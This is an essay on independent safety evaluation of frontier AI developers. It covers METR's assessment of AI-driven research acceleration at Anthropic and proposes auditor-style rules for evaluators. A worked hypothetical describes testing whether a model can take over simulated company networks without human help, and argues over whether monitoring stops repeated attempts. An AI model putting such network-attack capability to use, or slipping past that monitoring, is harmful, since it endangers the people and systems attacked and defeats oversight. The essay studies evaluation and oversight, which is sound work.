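Anthropic's August report made a claim about how much AI was speeding up its own research. This matters for safety because AI that helps build better AI could leave less time to notice and fix problems. METR investigated the claim from August 12 to October 29. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

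According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR received more data than it had expected. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to test those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

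Part of the evidence is public. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

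An outsider with only these numbers could conclude that the speed-up was large or that there was almost none. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is reasonable, because detailed evidence of how a company sped up its research is partly a set of instructions for doing it, and publishing it could worsen the risk METR was studying. Publishing it would also help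 Anthropic's competitors, so there are both safety and commercial reasons for the same redactions, and outsiders cannot tell which led to a particular one.

In September, METR staff member Cotra (2026) argued instead, in a personal capacity, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She also thought this would make it harder for AI companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators, which is the AI version of opinion shopping. Heavy redaction makes opinion shopping easier because a careless evaluator and a careful one can publish the same bare conclusion.

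### The disagreement over the August report

Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

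METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", as Brinsa also reports. The public wording was defensible, since the estimate was 1.97, but a reader would hardly have guessed that it was so close to two, or that the company was unsure whether the true figure was above or below two.

The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed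 from current models".

METR's publication five days earlier may have pushed Anthropic toward that statement, or it may have made no difference, because Anthropic had all the same data and more. In May, METR (2026) had also written that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access afterward, which a company looking for a compliant examiner would not have done.

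In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubted that METR's staff would pass the independence tests for auditors, and pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR publicly criticized its host's reports in the November reviews, which is some evidence against the concern about social ties but doesn't address Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority.

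### Who could receive a warning inside the company

METR's evidence came from Anthropic's staff and records. Anthropic's board, which can overrule its executives, could act on a warning. So could the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees created to represent the company's public mission, which elects most of the directors. The redactions applied to what METR published, so they did not prevent Anthropic from showing the full evidence to its own directors or trustees. But the directors and trustees can ask for that evidence only if they know it exists.

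In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a model's release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI said at the time that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. An outside evaluator's findings would then normally reach the committee through the executives who want to release the model. The committee can presumably call the evaluator directly, as Enron's audit committee could have called Andersen.

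No American law gives an AI evaluator the right to address any of these bodies. A contract could grant that right, and some may already do so, but most of these contracts are private. An evaluator without that right can ask for a meeting, or publish what its contract allows and hope the directors read it.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes the comparison with auditors unusually direct. Rule 10A-3 requires the company to have an audit committee, whose duties cover the accounts. The directors could also ask the committee to oversee safety evaluators, but they don't have to.

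| | Anthropic's financial auditor | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who engages it | The audit committee | Anthropic, by agreement |
| Who pays | Anthropic, in amounts the committee sets | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Whom it must tell about a disagreement | The audit committee | Nobody, unless its contract requires it |
| What it can publish while it keeps the work | Its opinion, but normally no account of disagreements | Its conclusions and criticisms, subject to redaction |
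| If it withholds approval | Anthropic has no valid annual report | Anthropic can carry on |
| If Anthropic ends the relationship | A public filing within four business days, with any serious disagreements | No equivalent filing |

The contrast holds, but it does not entirely favor the auditor. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's report while it was still working there. If an auditor had raised a similar objection to the accounts and settled it with management, investors would probably have heard nothing unless the auditor left. METR can speak more freely partly because companies don't need its approval to release a model. If they did, they would bargain much harder over what METR wrote.

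Securities law may cover some safety findings. A listed company can't mislead investors about material facts, and a serious safety problem could be material. But a risk can be grave for the public and still matter little to the share price. The duty also falls on the company, which doesn't have to ask an evaluator for its view before deciding what to tell investors.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, but can do so themselves. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for an evaluator and found none. They also commit to sending any available external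 reports to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluator's work can thus reach a regulator through the developer, but the public may see only a summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers that redact these documents must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as they can without revealing what the redactions protect, and must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

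SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An evaluator's public criticism could therefore give the state's attorney general a reason to examine a risk report. The law excuses statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so most disputes over wording would not lead to penalties.

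New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator, sets an independence test like the one for auditors, or gives evaluators a right to publish. A developer that drops its evaluator after a dispute doesn't have to announce it.

Congress could already find out more about the Anthropic case by subpoenaing the company for the full evidence, a suggestion Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In early December 2026, Congress was also considering three major proposals on frontier AI. According to the publication Transformer, all three would set up evaluations under a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies,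 where they would answer to the government instead of working under a contract. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is the closest pending equivalent to the rule that makes an auditor's refusal so damaging, because a developer without approval could not lawfully release the model.

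## Adapting the audit rules to AI evaluators

Four of the rules that protect auditors could be adapted for AI evaluators. An independent committee of the developer's board would hire the evaluator. The evaluator would have to tell that committee about any disagreements, refusals of access or lack of time. A developer that dropped its evaluator would have to announce the dismissal and publish a letter from the evaluator. If the board failed to act on a serious warning, the warning would go to a regulator. Researchers have proposed parts of this, and some of it needs no new law.

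### A dispute over two percentages

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test whether its new model can take over a simulated company network without human help. The evaluator runs 200 trials, each on a different network, and allows the model up to five attempts per trial. The model succeeds in 68 trials, or 34%. The developer runs its own test on the same networks but allows only one attempt at each, and the model succeeds in 24, or 12%. In its published safety policy, the developer promises stronger safeguards before release if the model succeeds in more than 20% of trials, but it doesn't specify how many attempts make up a trial.

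Both figures are accurate. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the model would succeed at least once in five attempts about 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). The evaluator measured a lower rate because the model fails on some networks no matter how many attempts it gets. The developer and the evaluator disagree about which test resembles an attack. The developer argues that its monitoring would block an attacker after one failed attempt, and the evaluator replies that the attacker could open another account.

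The evaluator delivers its findings on March 1. The developer plans to release the model on March 15 and to publish only the 12%. The evaluator's contract runs out on March 31, and the developer declines to renew it.

Today the evaluator would probably send its findings to the developer's safety team, which answers to management, so the directors might never see the 34%. If the contract let the developer veto publication, the public would read only the 12%, perhaps next to a sentence saying that an outside organization had also tested the model. California prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the 12% comes from a real test, and the developer could argue that it chose the test in good faith. Nobody would have to announce that the contract had lapsed, and the next evaluator would have no duty to ask the last one what had happened. The evaluator could break its contract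 and publish anyway, but it would risk being sued and losing access to other developers' models.

### Hiring by a board committee

Under an AI version of Rule 10A-3, directors who take no money from the developer beyond their board fees would choose the evaluator, agree on the scope of its work, set its budget and decide whether to renew its contract. The contract would guarantee access for a fixed term, so management could not end that access after a bad result. In the example, the executives who wanted to publish the 12% figure would no longer decide whether to rehire the evaluator.

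A board can arrange this now by passing a resolution, but it can reverse it just as easily. Stock exchanges could make the committee a condition of listing, as they did for audit committees. A listing rule would cover Anthropic, but only a statute could cover developers without listed shares.

The committee would probably have less power in practice than on paper, since management still influences the choice of auditors two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley. It would also have a conflict of interest that an audit committee mostly avoids. Shareholders lose money when accounts are false, so directors who represent them have a reason to want honest accounts. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, while shareholders might profit from an early release. The best remedy is probably to give the committee a written duty to the public, or to have people without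 a financial stake in the company choose the committee's members, much as Anthropic's trustees elect most of that company's directors.

### Who pays the evaluator

The committee would still be spending the company's money. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits and inspections in other fields and found good reasons to worry about this. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental audits were more accurate when a common fund paid the auditors than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. Raji and her co-authors therefore saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accrediting body choose AI evaluators, or a central fund pay them. They warned that an evaluation may be no different from a self-evaluation if the company selects and pays the evaluator, sets the scope and need not act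 on the results.

Brundage and colleagues also think that letting companies choose their own examiners has caused recurring problems. They suggest that examiners could be paid from a fund run by a regulator, by insurers, by business customers in high-stakes industries, or through a levy on AI developers. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to suit the everyday risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They don't recommend a particular arrangement and call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026.

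As long as developers pay their evaluators, the paper would limit the ties between them. Lead evaluators would own no shares in the company they assess, and people moving between an evaluator and a developer would have to wait before starting work at the other. Evaluators would also limit the share of their revenue that comes from any one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.

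A long contract, which John Burton suggested for auditors in 1974, protects the evaluator from being dropped after one bad result and gives it the time it needs to learn how a complicated company works. But it also gives the two sides time to become friendly. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. A fixed term of two or three years, followed by a change of lead evaluator, might be a reasonable compromise.

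### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes giving audits of AI agents three grades, each from 0 to 3, instead of describing the evaluator as either independent or not, as people often do. The first grade covers who controls the evaluator, from self-review (0) to an outside examiner whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access (3). The second covers the technology the two sides share, such as the same underlying model. The third covers who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades, because a single weakness can spoil the result.

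The evaluator in the example would score 2 for control, because it is a separate organization that the developer hires and pays. Moving the hiring decision from management to a board committee would not raise that score. If the evaluator's conclusions relied on logs the developer could edit, the evidence would score 1, and so would the whole audit.

The grade for shared technology is the most original part, and it matters more as evaluators use AI for their own work. Suppose an AI system and an AI checker each miss 10% of faults. Both miss the same fault 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. METR used free tokens from Anthropic to analyze much of Anthropic's data, so it presumably relied on Anthropic's models. That would lower METR's score unless people, or another company's model, checked the important steps.

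The grades work better as a checklist than as a measurement. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how many faults different kinds of audit would catch, but they assumed the main inputs instead of observing real audits. In the worst case in their model, an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof evidence (grade 1) catches 51.6% of faults, while the minimum they suggest for high-risk systems (grade 2) catches 45.8%. They therefore want audit reports to include all three scores along with the overall grade.

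### A small field that needs access

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. With so few people, strict independence rules could exclude most of those who know how to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies contribute as specialist subcontractors while someone else leads, and training academics to join evaluations.

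New laws could worsen the shortage. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has told a commission to recommend legislation on licensing AI auditors. Raji and her co-authors prefer accreditation by a professional body, because research on other occupations suggests licensing reduces supply and has mixed effects on quality.

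Evaluators' dependence on access to models is harder to solve. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can choose what to test, publish without restriction, continue its work from one model to the next, and test aggressively without risking its access. In the African projects and joint government tests they studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. A contract that guarantees access for several model releases would help, and a legal right to access would help more.

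The shortage of evaluators gives well-known ones some leverage, because a developer that drops one may struggle to find a replacement that journalists and customers take seriously. A small evaluation firm with one large client lacks this leverage.

### Directors who cannot judge the tests

Directors could ask why two tests gave 34% and 12%, and why the developer preferred the 12% result, which fell below its own 20% limit. Few could judge technical questions, such as whether a simulated network resembles a real one, so they would need a budget for their own advisers, as audit committees have.

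AI developers could also use internal audit, a department that checks how a company manages its risks. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that internal auditors are independent of senior management and report to the board, usually through the audit committee. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe three areas the department could examine: the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and how the company makes decisions. They favor an in-house head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, though outsiders then have to trust more of what they are told.

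In the example, internal audit staff could read the monitoring records, which the developer might not show to an outsider, and tell the committee whether the developer blocks attackers after one failed attempt. That would do much to settle the dispute. But even a rapid internal review takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues. The developer plans to release the model in two weeks, so the internal audit department would need to have tested the monitoring beforehand.

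Brundage and his co-authors consider internal audit too close to the company to reassure outsiders on its own. They are right, but directors still need it because they need someone with full access who does not answer to the executives. The EU's code of practice already expects signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

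### Telling the committee about problems

An AI version of AS 1301 would require the evaluator to report any disagreement that could affect a safety decision or what the developer tells the public. As in accounting, this would include settled disagreements. The evaluator would report directly to the committee, because management could otherwise present the 34% as a minor technical detail.

The evaluator would also report refused access and too little time. A developer can obstruct a test without refusing access. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who could send a model only a few queries at a time, or whose results became useless because the developer updated the model mid-test. Developers rarely gave access more than a few weeks before launch. Many of these problems are probably innocent, so the evaluator should report the effect without guessing at the motive. For example, it could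 write "We completed 200 of the 600 trials we planned," and directors could then ask why.

The same paper proposes that the evaluator draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without a good reason. If the developer in the example withheld its monitoring records, the evaluator would assume that attackers could try again. The paper cites the PCAOB's AS 3105 as a precedent, but an auditor under that standard usually withholds or qualifies its opinion instead of drawing an adverse inference. The tougher response makes sense for AI because a developer that doesn't need an opinion loses little if the evaluator withholds one. An independent arbitrator would settle access disputes quickly, which would protect developers from excessive requests.

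The duty should apply before the model's release, and earlier if the developer already uses it widely in-house, where it can also do harm. The evaluator should report in writing, because no inspectors like the PCAOB's would check its files afterward. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, but similarly argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

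On March 1, the committee would receive a short written notice with both percentages, the reason they differ, the 20% limit and the release date. It could tell management to publish both figures, delay the release or add safeguards. It could also side with management, but it would do so knowing about the 34%.

A contract can create this duty, and the committee can enforce it by replacing an evaluator that stays silent. But the committee can do this only if it learns of the silence, and an evaluator that wants more work may call its objection "preliminary" or mention it vaguely. To deal with this, Brundage and his co-authors propose a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. Raji and her co-authors had proposed a similar oversight board in 2022. California has made a start with two new laws. AB 1405 sets standards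 for the independence and integrity of registered AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a framework for organizations that verify AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

### Disagreeing without accounting rules

An auditor can tell management that GAAP does not allow its treatment of a contract, but an AI evaluator often has no such standard to cite and can say only that it would have run the test differently. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on AI audits, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. About two-thirds of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed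 to, and that there is little agreement on what the main risks are. A developer could therefore dismiss almost any bad result as a difference of method.

The two sides can avoid much of this by agreeing on the test in advance. Brundage and his co-authors recommend writing down the questions, measurements and criteria for success before anyone sees the results. If the developer had agreed in January to five attempts per trial, it could still argue in March that one attempt was more realistic, but it would have to explain to the committee why it changed its mind after seeing the 34% result. The agreed test should be a minimum, because evaluators often find the most important problem while looking for something else.

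Some disagreements don't require a common standard. The evaluator can say whether the developer ran the test it described, crossed a limit in its own policy, or published a fair summary. Even with written rules such as accounting standards, people have to use judgment. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent in a randomized trial, which is encouraging for a young field like AI evaluation.

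### Announcing that an evaluator has gone

A listed company has one auditor for its accounts, so a departure is easy to recognize. A developer may use several evaluators, each for one kind of risk or one model, and can let a contract lapse without dismissing anyone. An AI version of Item 304 would have to cover contracts that lapse, and also cuts in access so deep that the evaluator cannot continue. The developer in the example might file something like this:

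> On March 31 we let our contract with the evaluator lapse. It had tested our latest model's ability to attack computer networks, and the model succeeded in 34% of trials with up to five attempts each. We published a figure of 12%, from trials with one attempt. We disagreed with the evaluator about which test the 20% limit in our safety policy refers to. Our safety committee discussed this with the evaluator before we released the model. We have allowed the evaluator to answer its successor's questions fully. We have left the methods the model used in the attacks out of this notice.

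The evaluator would state in a letter whether it agreed with this account. It might add that the developer had refused its request for the monitoring records. The next evaluator would have to speak to the previous one before accepting the work, and the developer would have to disclose whether it had already consulted the new evaluator about the disputed test.

A developer could agree in its contract with an evaluator that the evaluator may publish a short statement when it leaves, whatever the confidentiality clause says. Requiring every developer to file a notice would take a rule. The SEC could write one for listed companies, but it focuses on investors, so a state might be a better choice. California could require developers to send such notices to its new registry.

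The main weakness would be the same as in accounting, where companies often disclose little and departing auditors let them. The evaluator might also fear a lawsuit. Brundage and his co-authors point out that evaluators usually have far less money than developers, and that a company could sue over honest findings that pushed down its share price. They suggest legal protection for evaluators that follow good practice, as long as it does not free both the evaluator and the developer from liability for the same harm. The evaluator's letter should have this protection, which departing auditors' letters lack.

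Raji and her co-authors also propose that evaluators file every audit report in a central registry, which would release summaries to the public or to people with a good reason to ask. An evaluator's departure would then matter less, because the 34% would be on record in March whether or not the evaluator kept its contract. The registry would also discourage developers from commissioning several evaluations and mentioning only the best one.

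### When nobody needs the evaluator's approval

A company must have an auditor's opinion, but a developer that drops its evaluator can still release its model the next day. This is probably the most important difference between auditing and AI evaluation, and it limits the effect of a departure notice, which might bring the developer only a few days of bad press.

A law could raise that cost by requiring developers to have an outside evaluation. Illinois has gone further than California and New York. A law its governor signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year and includes rules on access and publication. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews nationwide.

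Such a law could require a developer to get an evaluator's report before releasing a model, but allow the release even if the report is critical. Because a bad report would not stop the release, the developer would have less reason to bargain over the conclusions than a company has with its auditor. But it would still want a good report, so mandatory evaluation would lead to opinion shopping, which would make departure notices more useful.

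Brundage and colleagues suggest an intermediate option, in which the developer publishes a summary of the evaluator's report and the evaluator attests that the summary is fair. An evaluator that had found 34% could hardly attest to the fairness of a summary that mentioned only 12%. If developers had to publish this attestation, or big customers insisted on it, the evaluator would gain some of the power an auditor has from its signature, but only over the wording of the summary. Governments could also demand evaluations before buying AI for uses such as defense and health care.

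Requiring developers to announce an evaluator's departure could backfire if they have no duty to hire one. Developers that use no evaluators would have nothing to announce, and others might hire evaluators for one test at a time so that no contract ended early. A duty to have an evaluator would address this. Developers might also keep a poor evaluator to avoid the publicity of a departure. Requiring them to announce every ending, including ordinary ones, would reduce this problem because a notice would not look like an accusation.

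Cost is a smaller concern for the leading companies. Brundage and his co-authors estimate very roughly that a basic evaluation costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. That could be too much for a startup, so a law should probably exempt small developers or require less of them.

### Going to the regulator

An AI version of section 10A could keep the same steps. If management and the committee failed to respond adequately to a serious danger, the evaluator would report to the full board, and the regulator would have to be told within two business days.

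Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a serious danger. Section 10A covers illegal acts, but a dangerous model may be legal. They could instead use the developer's published safety policy as the standard. In the example, the evaluator believes that the model has crossed the 20% limit and that the developer plans to release it without the promised safeguards. If the board knew this and let the release go ahead, the evaluator would send its report to the regulator, which could then decide whether the right test was one attempt or five.

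Developers would respond by writing vaguer policies. Brundage and his co-authors find that many companies already set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about their safeguards. A law that relied on company policies would therefore need to set some minimum requirements for those policies, such as stating how many attempts a test allows. The two-day timetable may also be too slow, because a developer can release a model within hours of a board meeting. The law could require the developer to delay the release until the regulator had received the report.

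The regulator would need staff who understood the report and, to do much about it, the power to delay a release. The bills before Congress would provide that power, but none has passed. Until one does, a contract can allow an evaluator to talk to a government agency without breaching confidentiality, but it cannot oblige the agency to respond or stop other people from suing the evaluator.

Even a good law might produce as few reports as section 10A does. An AI evaluator that needed the developer's goodwill would have the same reasons as an auditor to decide that a borderline response from the board was adequate, so that no report was needed.

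### What the public would not see

A detailed account of how the model broke into the networks could help real attackers, and an evaluation can also contain trade secrets. These are good reasons to restrict parts of a report, but not to hide all of it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary to the public. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

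In the example, the committee and the regulator would see the model's methods, the networks and the monitoring records. The public would see the two percentages, the number of attempts, the 20% limit and the fact that the two sides disagreed. Nobody could learn how to attack a network from the public information, though the 34% figure might encourage an attacker to try the model. If so, the developer could delay publishing the figure until it had added safeguards, but only up to a fixed deadline. Other regulators make similar compromises. Raji and her co-authors note that the US Food and Drug Administration says nothing about a new medical device until it has decided on the application, and then publishes a summary without the confidential data.

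Readers of the summary would still have to trust the evaluator, as they do with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The evaluator should at least be able to say how much material the developer removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.

### What contracts can do and what needs a law

| | Possible now by contract or board resolution | Needs legislation or a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement by a board committee | The committee hires the evaluator, sets its budget and decides on renewal | Covering every developer and defining independence |
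| Notice to the committee | The evaluator must report disagreements, refused access and lack of time | Inspecting evaluators and penalizing silence |
| Notice of departure | The evaluator may publish a statement when it leaves | Making the developer file a notice and protecting the evaluator from lawsuits |
| Report to a regulator | The evaluator may contact a government body | A duty to report, deadlines and legal protection |

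The committee and the notices to it would be useful on their own, and the other two mechanisms depend on them. Without a written record from March 1, the developer and the evaluator could both say on March 31 that they had never disagreed. A regulator also can't tell whether a board ignored a warning without proof that the board received it. The departure notice also depends on a duty to have an evaluator, because otherwise the developer can go without one.

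Evaluators could get better terms before any law passes if they acted together. METR, SecureBio and several other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. If its members refused contracts that did not let them address the board and publish a closing statement, a developer that wanted a respected evaluator would have to accept both terms. But a developer that did not care who tested its models could still hire another evaluator or none, so the companies that most need independent evaluation might be the last to accept it.
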